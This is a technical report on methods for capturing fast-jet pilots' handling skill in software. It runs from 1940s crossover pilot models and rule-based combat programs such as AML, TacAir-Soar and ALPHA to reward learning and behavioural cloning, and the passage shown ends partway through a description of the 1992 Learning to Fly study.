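# Capturing fast-jet pilots' handling skill in software: methods, results and safety problems

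## Why flying skill is hard to write down

Capturing a pilot's handling skill in software means writing a program that can fly a manoeuvre as a good pilot would, or one that can tell a well-flown manoeuvre from a poor one. Handling is the moment-to-moment control of an aircraft's attitude, path and speed, as distinct from planning the mission. Engineers began work on the problem in the 1940s with equations that treated the pilot as a component in a control loop, and later turned to programs that learn from recorded flights or from people's judgements of them. This report is about fast jets, the British name for fighters, strike aircraft and the advanced trainers that prepare pilots for them, but most of the results come from simulators or from small drones and helicopters.

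Air forces could use such software to fly simulated opponents and to score trainees consistently. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Bristol study of simulated fast jets, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) list planning exercises and the testing of other software as further uses, and argue that a model would get more out of expert pilots' scarce time. The software must be more reliable in autopilots and uncrewed jets, because odd flying that would waste a training session in a simulator could make a real aircraft hit the ground.

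### What the pilot controls

Moving the stick sideways banks the aircraft, and moving it back or forward pitches the nose up or down. The rudder pedals swing the nose left or right, and the throttle sets the thrust. Pulling the stick back also raises the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical value, beyond which the wing stalls, meaning that lift falls sharply and drag rises (*FAA Safety Briefing*, a US Federal Aviation Administration magazine, 2011). According to the FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook*, a stall depends directly on angle of attack, not airspeed, so a pilot who pulls back hard enough can stall a fast-moving jet.

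Load factor is lift divided by weight, and pilots quote it in g. It is 1 in steady level flight and rises in a turn, because the wing has to both hold the aircraft up and bend its path.

An aircraft's height and speed both contribute to its mechanical energy, mgh + ½mV², where m is mass, h is height, V is speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing by weight gives the "energy height", h + V²/2g, the height the aircraft would reach if it traded all its speed for altitude. In an example from the FAA handbook, an aeroplane at 6,000 feet and 100 knots has the same energy height, about 6,500 feet, as one at 4,000 feet and 240 knots. Thrust adds energy and drag removes it, so energy height changes at a rate of (T − D)V/W, where T is thrust, D is drag and W is weight. The throttle therefore controls total energy, while the elevator, the tail surface that the stick moves to control pitch,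 mostly divides that energy between height and speed. In a hard turn, however, the elevator also affects the total, because pulling back on the stick in a steep bank raises drag so much that the aircraft loses energy faster than it would if the pilot merely closed the throttle.

Software already does much of the work of controlling a modern fast jet. The designers of the F-16 and the Eurofighter Typhoon gave up natural stability in pitch to make the aircraft more agile, so a computer moves the control surfaces many times a second to stop the nose from diverging. When pilots move the stick, they are in effect requesting a roll rate or a number of g. The computer works out the surface deflections and caps the request near the limits on load and angle of attack. Engineers could write this software because they could state exactly what it had to do: deliver the requested g, damp the oscillations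 and stay inside the limits. The pilot still decides what to request and when. In *Visual Scanning*, a study for the US Air Force, DeMaio, Parkinson and colleagues (1976) had already remarked that computerised aids had in many situations made physical control less important than processing information quickly and deciding correctly in real time.

### A level turn at 80 degrees of bank

Suppose a jet at 200 metres per second (about 390 knots) makes a level turn with its wings banked at φ = 80 degrees. To hold altitude, the vertical part of the lift must equal the weight, so the load factor is

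n = 1/cos φ = 1/cos 80° ≈ 5.8.

The horizontal part of the lift bends the path into a circle of radius

r = V²/(g tan φ) = 200²/(9.81 × 5.67) ≈ 720 metres,

and the jet reverses its heading in about 11 seconds. Dan Namowitz, in a training tip for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, gives the same load at 80 degrees, against only 2 g at 60 degrees, and warns that anything over 3.8 g puts an ordinary light aircraft at risk of structural damage. An F-16, with a design limit of 9 g, has margin to spare.

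The formula describes a turn that the jet has already entered, so nobody could learn from it when to start the roll, how quickly to pull or how much speed to give up.

To keep the turn level, the pilot has to match the pull to the bank. If the pilot holds 5.8 g but lets the bank slip to 82 degrees, the lift supports only about 80 per cent of the weight, and five seconds later the jet is about 24 metres lower and sinking at nearly 10 metres per second. If the pilot pulls before the roll is complete, the jet climbs. Managing speed is harder still, because the right speed depends on what the turn is for. Slowing from 200 to 180 metres per second loses as much energy as descending 390 metres, but it tightens the circle to a radius of about 580 metres. That is worthwhile if the pilot must point the nose at something inside the turn, but not if the jet will need to climb straight afterwards. Slowing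 also brings the jet closer to its stalling speed, which grows with the square root of load factor and in this turn is about 2.4 times its value in level flight.

An engineer can compute the best turn once somebody has defined "best". Pilots plainly have a working definition, since they fly such turns and criticise each other's, but it is difficult to get it from them.

### Skill that people cannot state

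Skill or judgement that a person can use but cannot fully state is usually called tacit knowledge, a term from the work of Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, in the 1950s and 1960s. His favourite example was the cyclist, who stays upright without being able to explain how. Polanyi's own explanation was that a cyclist who starts to tip must steer towards the side of the fall, on a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. For small angles this is the same relation as the formula for the jet's turn, but knowing it does little to help a beginner ride a bicycle.

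The brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus, an operations researcher and a philosopher at Berkeley, applied the idea to pilots in work that the US Air Force paid for. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), they argued that learners move away from rules as their skill grows. The novice pilot reads instruments and applies taught rules to features that anyone could recognise, such as the angle of the horizon. The competent pilot has met enough real situations to see patterns in them, such as "verging on stall conditions", and knows guidelines for correcting each one. The proficient pilot also senses what matters for the goal at hand. For example, a proficient pilot intent on landing attends to position on the approach and to the angle between the nose and the direction of travel, and ignores the ground beyond the runway, but still works out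 the correction from a remembered maxim. The expert no longer needs the maxim, because the store of past situations has grown so large that each new one immediately prompts a response. Expert pilots told the brothers that they no longer felt they were flying an aeroplane, only that they were flying. If they stopped to think about what they were doing, they did it worse. Mastery, the last stage, is the expert's performance in moments of complete absorption and involves no further mental capacity.

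In *The Scope, Limits, and Training Implications of Three Models*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1979) described what a rule-based account of a pilot would need: a list of cues, a grid of categories for each cue, and a table giving a response for every combination. A digital computer could run such a table. But they held that an experienced pilot sees directly that the aircraft is high on the approach and "can give no rule for computing" that impression from the instruments.

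The evidence behind the model is thin. For flying, it consists of interviews with pilots and instruction manuals. The brothers also cited laboratory results, including a logic puzzle that 22 of 24 people solved when it involved stamps on envelopes but only 7 solved when it used arbitrary symbols. This shows that familiar material helps people reason, but not that experts have stopped using rules. The 1980 report acknowledges that no argument in principle excludes abstract rules stored without the performer's awareness.

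DeMaio and colleagues had come closer to a direct test, though they used slides rather than flight. Student pilots learn a "cross-check", a set order for scanning the instruments, often a wagon wheel with the artificial horizon at the hub. The researchers showed 12 students and 12 instructors two-second views of the panel of a T-37, a jet trainer, and asked them to spot any instrument that was off its assigned value. A pilot who always scans in the same order should always respond more slowly to instruments late in that order. Four students showed this pattern and no instructor did, yet the instructors were more accurate and faster, averaging about 1.8 seconds against 2.0. DeMaio and colleagues concluded that instructors adapt their scan to the task, but noted that instructors might also recheck instruments out of a habit learned in the air, which would blur any fixed order. Under either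 explanation, the order taught to students did not describe the instructors' scanning well.

In *Effect of Pilot Expertise on Visual Scanning and Precision of Flight Maneuvers*, Vantrepotte, Dubois and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 38 French Air Force pilots in a simulator of a Cirrus SR20, a light propeller aircraft. In turns at 30 degrees of bank, novices strayed further from the assigned bank and altitude than cadets or expert instructors did, but the groups' gaze did not differ significantly. A difference appeared only in climbs and descents, where experts spent about a fifth of their time looking at the pitch indication and novices about a tenth. With 33 usable recordings, the study could have missed a modest difference in the turns, but where the experts looked did not obviously explain why their turns were better.

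Expertise is not wholly tacit, however. Bewley and colleagues write that "experts know good handling when they see it" but cannot always say why, though they concede in a footnote that the expert's mental model is probably partly tacit and partly explicit. They treat it as wholly tacit to test how well a system can do under that restriction, and expect that a practical system would do better with some hand-written knowledge added. The Dreyfus brothers also allow for explicit reasoning. In their 1979 report, an experienced pilot has to think out which movements will produce the desired manoeuvre when the aircraft is unfamiliar or its controls are damaged. The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into somatic, relational and collective kinds. According to Kiesling in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, Collins holds that Polanyi made the subject seem more mysterious than it is.

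A separate dispute is whether a machine could learn the tacit part. According to ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How*, Hubert Dreyfus believed that expertise depends so deeply on having a body that even machine learning could not produce it. That view is hard to reconcile with a later essay in which Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed neural networks because a computer could acquire a skill without the programmer needing a theory of it. Learned agents have since flown real fighters, with safety pilots aboard ready to take control, so the question can at least be tested.

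### The turn in numbers

Programs that learn to fly need the turn as data, which the field describes in standard terms. The *state* is the quantities that describe the jet and its surroundings at one instant, such as altitude, speed, bank, pitch and angle of attack. An *action* is a control input at that instant, such as a little more back stick. A *trajectory* is the record of states and actions from the start of the roll until the wings are level again. A *policy* is the function that chooses an action from the current state. Part of a policy might be "if the nose is dropping and the bank is past 80 degrees, take off some bank".

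A *reward function* scores each moment of the flight, and the *return* is the sum of those scores over the trajectory. An invented reward for the turn might deduct, each second, one point for every 10 metres of height error and one for every 5 metres per second of lost speed. Suppose flight A averages 5 metres of height error and flies 20 metres per second slow, while flight B averages 30 metres of error and flies 5 metres per second slow. Over 11 seconds, A's return is about −50 and B's is −44, so B scores better. Doubling the penalty for height error changes the returns to −55 and −77, so A scores better. Both rewards look reasonable, and choosing between them depends on how the pilot weighs height error against lost speed, which a pilot is unlikely to be able to state.

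The choice of reward matters because *reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to obtain a high total reward, though many versions count later rewards slightly less than immediate ones. A policy trained on the first reward will learn to hold speed and let height drift, even if the pilot intended something else.

### Ask, record or judge

Engineers have three ways to capture the skill. One is to ask the pilot and write the answer as a policy, in equations or rules. Others can read and check the policy before anything flies, but it contains only what the pilot managed to put into words. Bewley and colleagues expect that getting this knowledge from pilots would take a long time.

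Recording pilots as they fly avoids the need for them to describe their skill in words. Given enough recorded trajectories, a program can learn to reproduce the pilot's actions (*behavioural cloning*) or infer a reward function that would explain them (*inverse reinforcement learning*). However, recording uses up expert flying time, and a log of stick movements mixes what the pilot intended with slips and corrections.

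The remaining method is to have the pilot judge flights flown by someone or something else. In *Understanding pilot decision-making*, Amel applied this to decisions rather than handling. Five expert pilots rated hypothetical diversions to other airports that differed in distance, runway direction, runway length, and radar and fuel conditions. Amel used the ratings to model how much each factor mattered, found signs that the weight of one factor depended on the others, and used the experts' decisions to build feedback for trainees. For handling, researchers have mostly preferred comparisons to ratings. In *preference learning*, the judge says only which of two trajectories is better, and a program infers a reward function from many such answers. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), a companion study with the defence company Thales, cites psychological experiments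 in which people found comparisons easier than absolute marks and made them more consistently, partly because a marking scale held in memory drifts. However, each comparison provides little information. "B was better" is one bit about two 11-second flights, and the program still has to work out which parts of the flights led the judge to prefer B.

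## Equations and hand-written rules for the pilot's task, 1940s to 2016

The first mathematical models of a pilot developed from research on gunnery. During the Second World War, the British electrical engineer Arnold Tustin studied people steering a power-driven gun by hand and looked for an equation linking the error they saw to the movement they made. He hoped the relationship would be roughly linear, so that engineers could apply their existing theory of linear feedback in automatic machinery to the gunner too. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974), a review written for NATO's aerospace research group, treats Tustin as the pioneer of the field. After the war, the US Navy and Air Force paid for similar measurements on pilots.

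Before the Second World War, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan argued in a report for Britain's Aeronautical Research Committee that a pilot who controls one machine according to certain laws will change them, perhaps subconsciously, in another, and that there were too many possible laws to analyse. Later measurements showed that pilots do change their behaviour to suit each aircraft, but in such a way that pilot and aircraft together behave much the same from one aircraft to another.

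### The crossover model

The experiments reduced flying to correcting a single error, the gap between a randomly moving target and the output of a simulated vehicle. A screen showed the gap, and the subject moved a stick to close it. In most of McRuer and Krendel's examples, the subject was one professional instructor pilot, who held a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger while an analogue computer simulated the aircraft.

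When the stick set the vehicle's rate of movement, roughly as sideways stick sets a jet's roll rate, the pilot's stick movements looked like a scaled copy of the error, delayed by 0.14 seconds. When the stick set acceleration instead, as in a spacecraft with its dampers off, the pilot responded to the error's rate of change, with a delay of 0.43 seconds. The table gives four of the cases. Dividing by s means accumulating a signal over time, multiplying by s means taking its rate of change, and e^(−τs) means a delay of τ seconds. K_c and K_p are constants for the sensitivity of the vehicle and the pilot, respectively.

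| What the stick sets | Vehicle | Pilot | Delay τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position (a less trained subject, not a pilot) | K_c | K_p·e^(−τs)/s | 0.18 s |
| Rate | K_c/s | K_p·e^(−τs) | 0.14 s |
| Rate, after a lag | K_c/[s(s + 3)] | K_p·(s + 3)·e^(−τs) | 0.16 s |
| Acceleration | K_c/s² | K_p·s·e^(−τs) | 0.43 s |

Multiplying vehicle by pilot gives the same form in every row. This is the crossover model:

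Y_p·Y_c = ω_c·e^(−τs)/s,

where Y_p is the pilot, Y_c is the vehicle and ω_c = K_p·K_c. It means that the aircraft closes the error at a rate of ω_c times the error the pilot saw τ seconds earlier. If ω_c is 4 radians per second and the pilot sees a bank error of 5 degrees, the aircraft will be rolling towards the target at 20 degrees per second one delay later.

ω_c is called the crossover frequency because the strength of the combined response crosses 1 there. The pilot largely cancels errors that change more slowly than this and can do little about faster ones. McRuer and Krendel derive an approximate "1/3 law" for the remaining error. If the target's movements contain frequencies up to ω_i, the mean-square error is (1/3)(ω_i/ω_c)² times the mean-square movement of the target. For ω_i = 1 radian per second, raising ω_c from 2 to 4 radians per second cuts the typical error from 29 to 14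 per cent of the target's movement, so a pilot who wants precision has reason to react more strongly.

The delay limits how far this can go. Consider an error that swings back and forth as a sine wave. The 1/s in the model makes the correction lag by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, at any frequency. The delay adds ω·τ radians, or 57.3·ω·τ degrees. If the total reaches 180 degrees at the crossover frequency, each correction arrives upside down and at full strength, so it sustains the swing it was meant to remove. The distance from that point is the phase margin:

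phase margin = 180° − 90° − 57.3·ω_c·τ = 90° − 57.3·ω_c·τ.

At a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds leaves a phase margin of about 44 degrees, and a delay of 0.35 seconds leaves about 10. The margin falls to zero when the crossover frequency times the delay, ω_c·τ, equals π/2. This happens at 7.9 radians per second for the shorter delay and 4.5 for the longer one. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare put a pilot's typical delay at 0.1 to 0.25 seconds and note that the human ultimately sets the upper limit on crossover frequency.

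The model makes one aspect of skill measurable. With training, a subject's ω_c rises until it levels off, and McRuer and Krendel argue that such measurements can replace vague descriptions of skill as deft timing. The measurements also show that adaptation can slow a pilot's response. In the table, the pilot's delay is three times as long when the pilot has to anticipate an accelerating vehicle. The model is still in use. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) uses the crossover form as the reference for a simulated pilot who has to adapt to an aircraft with uncertain dynamics.

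The equation leaves out a good deal even within tracking. Part of each subject's output, which Tustin called the remnant, was not linearly related to the error. The equation also holds only near the crossover frequency, for a practised person doing a steady task. McRuer and Krendel needed further models for pilots who can see a target's path ahead, and for sudden large corrections. More important for capturing handling skill, someone has to give the model its target. In the level turn at 80 degrees of bank, the model could estimate how tightly a pilot would hold altitude, but not how the pilot would choose to fly the turn.

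### Pilot-induced oscillation

The model was more successful at explaining how a good pilot and a sound aircraft can together produce oscillations that do not die away. The longer delay of 0.35 seconds could arise in a jet whose filters, computers and actuators add 0.15 seconds to the pilot's own 0.2. With 10 degrees of phase margin the loop is still stable, but each swing dies away slowly. If the pilot then reacts about an eighth more strongly, as people do close to the ground, ω_c reaches 4.5 and the swing no longer dies away. Its period is four times the delay, or 1.4 seconds. The pilot is pushing the nose down when it has already begun to fall and pulling it up when it has already begun to rise.

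Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation, although the pilot's actions might cause no trouble in another aircraft. The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) uses the term "aircraft-pilot coupling" instead, and compares two example aircraft under an idealised pilot who adds no delay. One reaches the edge of stability at 6.17 radians per second and the other, which is highly susceptible to oscillation, at 3.54, so a pilot cannot control the second as tightly before it starts to oscillate.

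Control surfaces can move only so fast, so a constant delay does not fully explain the instability. If the stick and flight computer together command a sine-wave movement whose peak speed is twice what the actuator can deliver, the surface traces a triangular wave that peaks about 38 degrees late, enough to reduce a margin of 44 degrees to 6. At three times the available speed, the lag is 58 degrees. The surface also moves less than commanded, which would make the loop more stable if the pilot did not react. But a pilot whose jet is responding weakly will tend to pull harder, which drives the surface further into its limit. In a jet without natural pitch stability, the computer also needs these surfaces to stop the nose from diverging. The crossover model has no rate limit, so it cannot predict that a jet that looks safe for small stick movements can become unstable quite suddenly when the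 movements grow.

Something like this happened to the YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter, at Edwards Air Force Base in April 1992. The test pilot, Tom Morgenfeld, was going around after a low approach with the afterburners lit. He had just raised the undercarriage, which changed how the control software responded to the stick. About 40 feet above the runway, the nose began to pitch up and down. The horizontal tail surfaces hit their rate limits, the swings grew, and the jet struck the runway on its belly and burned. Morgenfeld survived.

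The Swedish Gripen had two such accidents, both with Lars Rådeström at the controls. The first prototype crashed while landing in February 1989, on its sixth flight, and Saab revised the control software. In August 1993 a production aircraft went out of control during a low-speed display over Stockholm, and Rådeström ejected. Rate limits are central to the explanation of the second crash. Large, rapid stick movements called for the control surfaces to move faster than they could, and the jet fell behind its pilot's commands. Saab later added a filter that reduces this lag when the surfaces reach their limit. Rate limits are less clearly a leading cause of the 1989 crash, for which accounts give more weight to poorly tuned control laws in gusty air. Researchers had built the theory on laboratory rigs, and these accidents showed in real fast jets that pilot and aircraft have to be designed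 as one system.

### The best possible human, and a scale for opinions

In 1970 David Kleinman, Sheldon Baron and William Levison approached the problem from the other end. Their optimal control model starts from the assumption that a trained pilot does as well as a human body allows, and then calculates what that would look like. The simulated pilot sees each instrument with some random noise and a delay. A statistical filter estimates the aircraft's present state from those readings, a predictor makes up for the delay, and a set of multipliers converts the estimate into stick movements, which also contain noise. The multipliers are those that minimise a cost such as

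J = average of (q₁·height error² + q₂·speed error² + r·stick rate²).

This approach handles several instruments and controls at once, which is awkward in the crossover model, and it reproduced laboratory tracking data well. But the analyst has to supply the weights. The analyst can often set r by requiring a realistic lag in the simulated muscles, about a tenth of a second. The ratio of q₁ to q₂, however, is the same trade-off between height and speed that decided between the two invented flights in the level turn, and the ratio a particular pilot thinks is right cannot be derived mathematically.

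Feedback equations work best where engineers can define the error themselves. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes an automatic gun run for the F-16, called "Death Claw", that had some success against ground targets but was not viable against other aircraft. With a ground target, the controller has a fairly simple aiming error to reduce, but an airborne opponent reacts, and the best place to point now depends on where both aircraft will be several seconds later.

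Test pilots were meanwhile judging aircraft by feel, and engineers needed to record those judgements consistently. George Cooper of NASA and Robert Harper of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory published the standard method in 1969. Before the flight, the team defines a task and two levels of performance, "desired" and "adequate". In a level turn these might be to stay within 50 feet and 100 feet of the assigned altitude. After flying it, the pilot works through three questions:

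- Is the aircraft controllable? If not, it gets a 10.
- Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9.
- Is it satisfactory without improvement? If not, the rating is 4, 5 or 6, and otherwise it is 1, 2 or 3.

Within each group, the pilot chooses the number whose short description matches how hard they had to work. A 3 means that desired performance took minimal compensation for the aircraft's faults, and a 4 means that it took moderate compensation. Two jets could therefore fly almost identical turns and receive different ratings, because the scale includes effort that a recording of the flight path would not show.

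The scale makes good use of pilots' tacit knowledge because they do not have to explain a rule. They fly a stated task and then rate how the aircraft handled in it. McRuer and Krendel class the ratings as "highly structured but nonetheless subjective". The numbers are also only ranks, since nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. A program cannot learn handling directly from the rating, because it describes the aircraft in a given task and does not show whether the pilot flew a turn well or which part of it was poor.

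### NASA's Adaptive Maneuvering Logic

Equations were of little use for choosing the next manoeuvre, so engineers used rules instead. In 1968 NASA's Langley Research Center commissioned a computer opponent for its air combat simulator, in which each pilot sat in a cockpit inside a 40-foot dome. Langley wanted an opponent that behaved consistently, so that differences between pilots would not obscure differences between aircraft designs.

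Burgin, Fogel and Phelps (1975), in *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program*, describe the result, known as AML. They first considered working as flying instructors do, by defining the classical combat manoeuvres and the situations that call for each one, then connecting them with a decision tree. The instruction manuals were useless for this. One told the pilot to use a high-speed yo-yo, in which an attacker climbs out of a turn and drops back in, when it "becomes apparent" that staying inside the defender's turn will be impossible. An instructor in the back seat can help a student learn to recognise that moment, but a programmer needs to know what makes it apparent. The decision tree would also have needed changing for every new pair of aircraft, and fighter pilots told the team that they rarely completed classical manoeuvres because their opponents kept interrupting them.

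AML therefore builds manoeuvres from small pieces, each defined by bank angle, load factor and thrust. It chooses the next piece every half-second to two seconds.

The program first predicts the opponent's path by fitting a curve through three past positions, typically a second apart, and extending it two to four seconds ahead. It has no direct information about which way the opponent's aircraft is pointing, so it assumes the wings are perpendicular to the plane of the curve. The resulting estimate of the nose's direction is usually within 20 degrees of the true direction.

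The program then sets up a few trial manoeuvres. If the AML jet is already turning, these are continuing the turn, flying straight, and turning as hard as possible in a plane tilted to either side of the present one, usually by 5, 10 or 15 degrees. The program may add a hard turn towards the opponent's expected position, a path that would intercept the opponent, or, when the situation is getting worse, a defensive turn. For each trial, it predicts the AML jet's path as an arc of a circle, ignoring thrust and drag to save computing time.

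The program then answers 15 yes-or-no questions about each trial's predicted outcome. They include whether the opponent is in front of the jet, whether the jet is behind the opponent, and whether the opponent is in view but cannot see the jet. Others cover weapon range, whether the two jets are closing at a useful speed, and whether the angle to the opponent is shrinking at a suitable rate. At 90 degrees off the nose, for example, the angle should be falling by 10 to 30 degrees per second, which would bring the opponent dead ahead in three to nine seconds. The last question is whether the jet will have about as much energy as the opponent or slightly more, since a large surplus would be better used for manoeuvring. Each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0. The program multiplies the answers by weights, adds them up and flies the trial with the highest total.

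In an example with invented scores, continuing the present turn gets 9 points, turning in the plane to the left 12, turning in the plane to the right 7 and flying straight 8, so the jet rolls left. But if the left-hand turn would end below 300 feet, a further question with a weight of −13 reduces its score to −1, and the jet continues its present turn. The program also checks the dive angle at every step of the simulation. If the angle exceeds 80 per cent of the steepest from which the jet could still recover, the program makes a new decision at once. If it exceeds that steepest angle, the program allows only a straight pull-up.

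In the terms used for learning systems, the 15 questions amount to a hand-written reward function, and the search through trial manoeuvres amounts to a policy. The expert knowledge is in the questions, some of which came from manuals and conversations with fighter pilots, and others from studying AML's own fights or from engineering judgement. Burgin and colleagues report that nobody had systematically optimised the questions' weights and that they were usually all set to 1. The choice of questions still made some considerations count more than others. For example, being behind an opponent who is in view and in range earns points under several overlapping questions.

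Burgin and colleagues report that AML "wins" most of its simulated fights against experienced fighter pilots, and that pilots received it enthusiastically. This is the developers' own account, and AML had the advantage of receiving the opponent's exact position, while human pilots had to keep the other aircraft in sight and estimate its range. Still, it is good evidence that a short list of questions and a few seconds of prediction could produce effective tactics in a simulator.

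AML largely left out handling. Burgin and colleagues state that they did not try to represent the aircraft's dynamics in terms of handling qualities. AML had two throttle settings, full afterburner and idle with the speed brakes out. It did roll at realistic rates between manoeuvres, but mainly because instant changes of bank would have misrepresented the aircraft's performance and looked wrong to human opponents. None of its questions covered whether a turn was smooth, or whether the pull matched the bank as the roll finished. NASA kept paying for improvements, and *Rule-Based Air Combat Simulation* (Burgin and Sidor, 1988) describes a later version built more explicitly around rules.

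### Thousands of rules

By the 1980s expert systems, programs that apply large collections of if-then rules taken from specialists, had become fashionable, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA wanted one for the cockpit. Pilot's Associate began in 1986, with teams led by Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas. It was meant to help the pilot of a single-seat fighter, not replace them. Separate modules assessed the tactical situation, monitored the aircraft's systems, revised the route and proposed tactics. Another was meant to infer the pilot's intentions so that the system could show the right information at the right time. The teams demonstrated it in simulators. It captured part of what a good second crew member might know, but the pilot still flew the aircraft, so the project had little need to describe handling.

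TacAir-Soar went further by flying simulated aircraft with no human in the cockpit. John Laird, Randolph Jones and colleagues, mostly at the University of Michigan, built it in the 1990s for large military exercises. It ran on Soar, a general architecture for modelling human problem-solving. In each cycle, all the rules that match the current situation simultaneously propose possible steps, such as closing on a target or turning for home. Other rules rank the proposals, and the program carries out the one ranked highest. If the ranking doesn't produce a single choice, or the step is too broad to carry out directly, Soar sets up a smaller goal and repeats the process. For example, "intercept that aircraft" can break down into getting into range, choosing a missile, firing and then turning to keep the target on radar.

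TacAir-Soar had about 5,200 rules, according to its developers' 1999 article in *AI Magazine*. Its largest test was Synthetic Theater of War 97, an operational training exercise in October 1997, in which it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours, with 722 scheduled sorties. It took orders in flight, spoke to simulated controllers and flew in formation. The exercise was a severe test of reliability, though every aircraft in it was simulated. The aim was believable behaviour across many kinds of mission, so the result does not show how TacAir-Soar would have done in a close dogfight with a good pilot.

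TacAir-Soar's rules mostly did not cover handling. The program chose a heading, altitude and speed, and the underlying simulation software flew the aircraft to them. A rule could specify a hard turn to 270 degrees, but the flight model determined how the aircraft rolled into it. This division of labour suited an exercise with hundreds of sorties, in which trainees would see the aircraft mostly on radar. The programmers used the 5,200 rules to encode what pilots could describe in words, such as procedures, radio calls and tactics.

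### ALPHA: rules tuned by evolution

ALPHA, which appeared in 2016, still used rules, but a computer did much of the tuning. Nick Ernest, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Cincinnati, developed it at his company Psibernetix with collaborators including researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory.

ALPHA's rules used fuzzy logic, which replaces sharp categories with degrees. An ordinary rule might treat an opponent at 9.9 miles as "near" and one at 10.1 as "far". In a fuzzy system both are partly near and partly far, and the rules for each category contribute in proportion, so the output changes gradually. This suits the way people talk about flying, but the number of rules can become unmanageable. With ten inputs and three categories for each, a complete table needs 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules. ALPHA's "genetic fuzzy tree" divides the problem among many small systems that pass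 their results along. If each took only two inputs, nine of them could combine the same ten quantities with 81 rules. However, somebody has to decide which inputs belong together, and the smaller tree cannot represent every combination that the full table could.

An evolutionary search then sets the details, such as where "near" turns into "far", so no pilot has to specify them exactly. The computer creates many versions of the rules, runs each through simulated missions and scores the results. It combines the better versions, makes some random changes and repeats the process over many generations. People no longer write every rule, but they still choose the structure of the tree and decide how missions are scored, so the system still depends on their judgement.

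The publicity went well beyond the published evidence. The University of Cincinnati announced in June 2016 that Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel and experienced combat instructor, had failed to shoot down ALPHA in repeated attempts and that ALPHA had shot him down every time in long engagements. News reports presented this as artificial intelligence defeating a top fighter pilot. The accompanying article, in the *Journal of Defense Management*, is presented as a white paper with preliminary results. Its main evidence about human opponents is the assessment of Lee, who is one of its authors. The US Federal Trade Commission later won a case against the journal's publisher, OMICS, for misrepresenting its peer review. None of this means that the reported fights did not happen, but one expert's experience in a simulator cannot establish how ALPHA would do against a range of pilots. A mission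 score based on kills and survival also does not measure how well ALPHA flew by a test pilot's standards.

### Why interviews became the bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found the field of expert systems, identified acquiring knowledge as its bottleneck. Computers could apply rules quickly enough, but getting the rules out of specialists took far longer, because a programmer had to interview them, guess at a rule, run it, show them the result and find out what they had forgotten to mention.

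In some earlier air combat simulations, programmers had written pilots' opinions directly into the decision logic for a particular type of aircraft. Burgin and colleagues, who designed AML, ruled out pilot opinion as their main input because such rules would not carry over to a jet with different turning performance. As rules accumulate, a new one can also interfere with old ones in situations that no interview covered, and the people best able to notice are the same few pilots who were interviewed.

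Handling posed a further problem that more interviews would not necessarily solve. A pilot can tell a programmer to begin the pull as the bank comes on, but the programmer needs a rate, a starting angle and a correction for speed. Any numbers the pilot supplies may be a reconstruction of what the hands do, and the Dreyfus brothers' account of expertise suggests that the best pilots could be the least reliable sources. The crossover experiments avoided this difficulty by measuring pilots' hand movements, but only for a task in which the target was already on the screen. By the 1990s researchers were applying the same idea to whole flights and using programs to induce the rules from flight logs.

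*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) lists expert systems among the common approaches to one-against-one air combat and describes reinforcement learning as unrestricted by the quantity or quality of expert data. This claim is reasonable when the aim is to win, because a simulator can count hits without an expert, but less convincing when the aim is a well-flown turn, because the reward then has to come from somebody who knows good handling.

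## Copying recorded control actions in simulators, 1990 to 2004

Donald Michie, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research in Britain, proposed having a computer work out the rules from recordings instead of interviews. He coined the term "behavioural cloning" for this method and called the resulting programs clones. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, argued that a learning program with enough recordings of a trained expert can construct rules for acting much as the expert does, even when the expert cannot state them. They also regarded the rules as a symbolic description of the skill, so the method could help explain the skill as well as produce an autopilot.

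Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, used the fighter pilot as the typical case of a skill performed without conscious planning. A fighter responds too quickly for its pilot to plan consciously, whereas a 747 pilot has to, because the flaps take several seconds to move and the aircraft takes longer to respond.

The best evidence that people cannot write the rules themselves came from a simpler task, balancing a simulated pole on a moving cart. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) describes eight students who learned to do this. They saw only four bars on a screen and did not know what system they were controlling, and the simulation ran at an eighth of real speed. Two of them, who had each succeeded at least once, then tried to write down their method as a program. After about a week they had many versions,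 typically of some 30 lines, and none could complete the task. A one-line rule from control theory, a weighted sum of the four quantities on the screen, can do it. One of the two students later gave recordings of his own control to a learning program and obtained several controllers that worked. By then he knew that he was balancing a pole, and he had made two especially tidy recordings, so his results are not directly comparable with the earlier attempts.

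### Learning to Fly

Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie (1992) moved from balancing poles to a whole flight in *Learning to Fly*. Three subjects each flew a simulated Cessna 150, a light propeller aircraft, 30 times. They used a mouse as the stick and keys for the throttle and flaps, and left the rudder alone. The flight had seven stages:

1. Take off and climb to 2,000 feet.
2. Level out and fly to a point 32,000 feet from the start.
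3. Turn right to a heading of about 330 degrees.
4. At 42,000 feet from the start, turn left, back towards the runway.
5. Line up with the runway.
6. Descend, staying in line.
7. Land.

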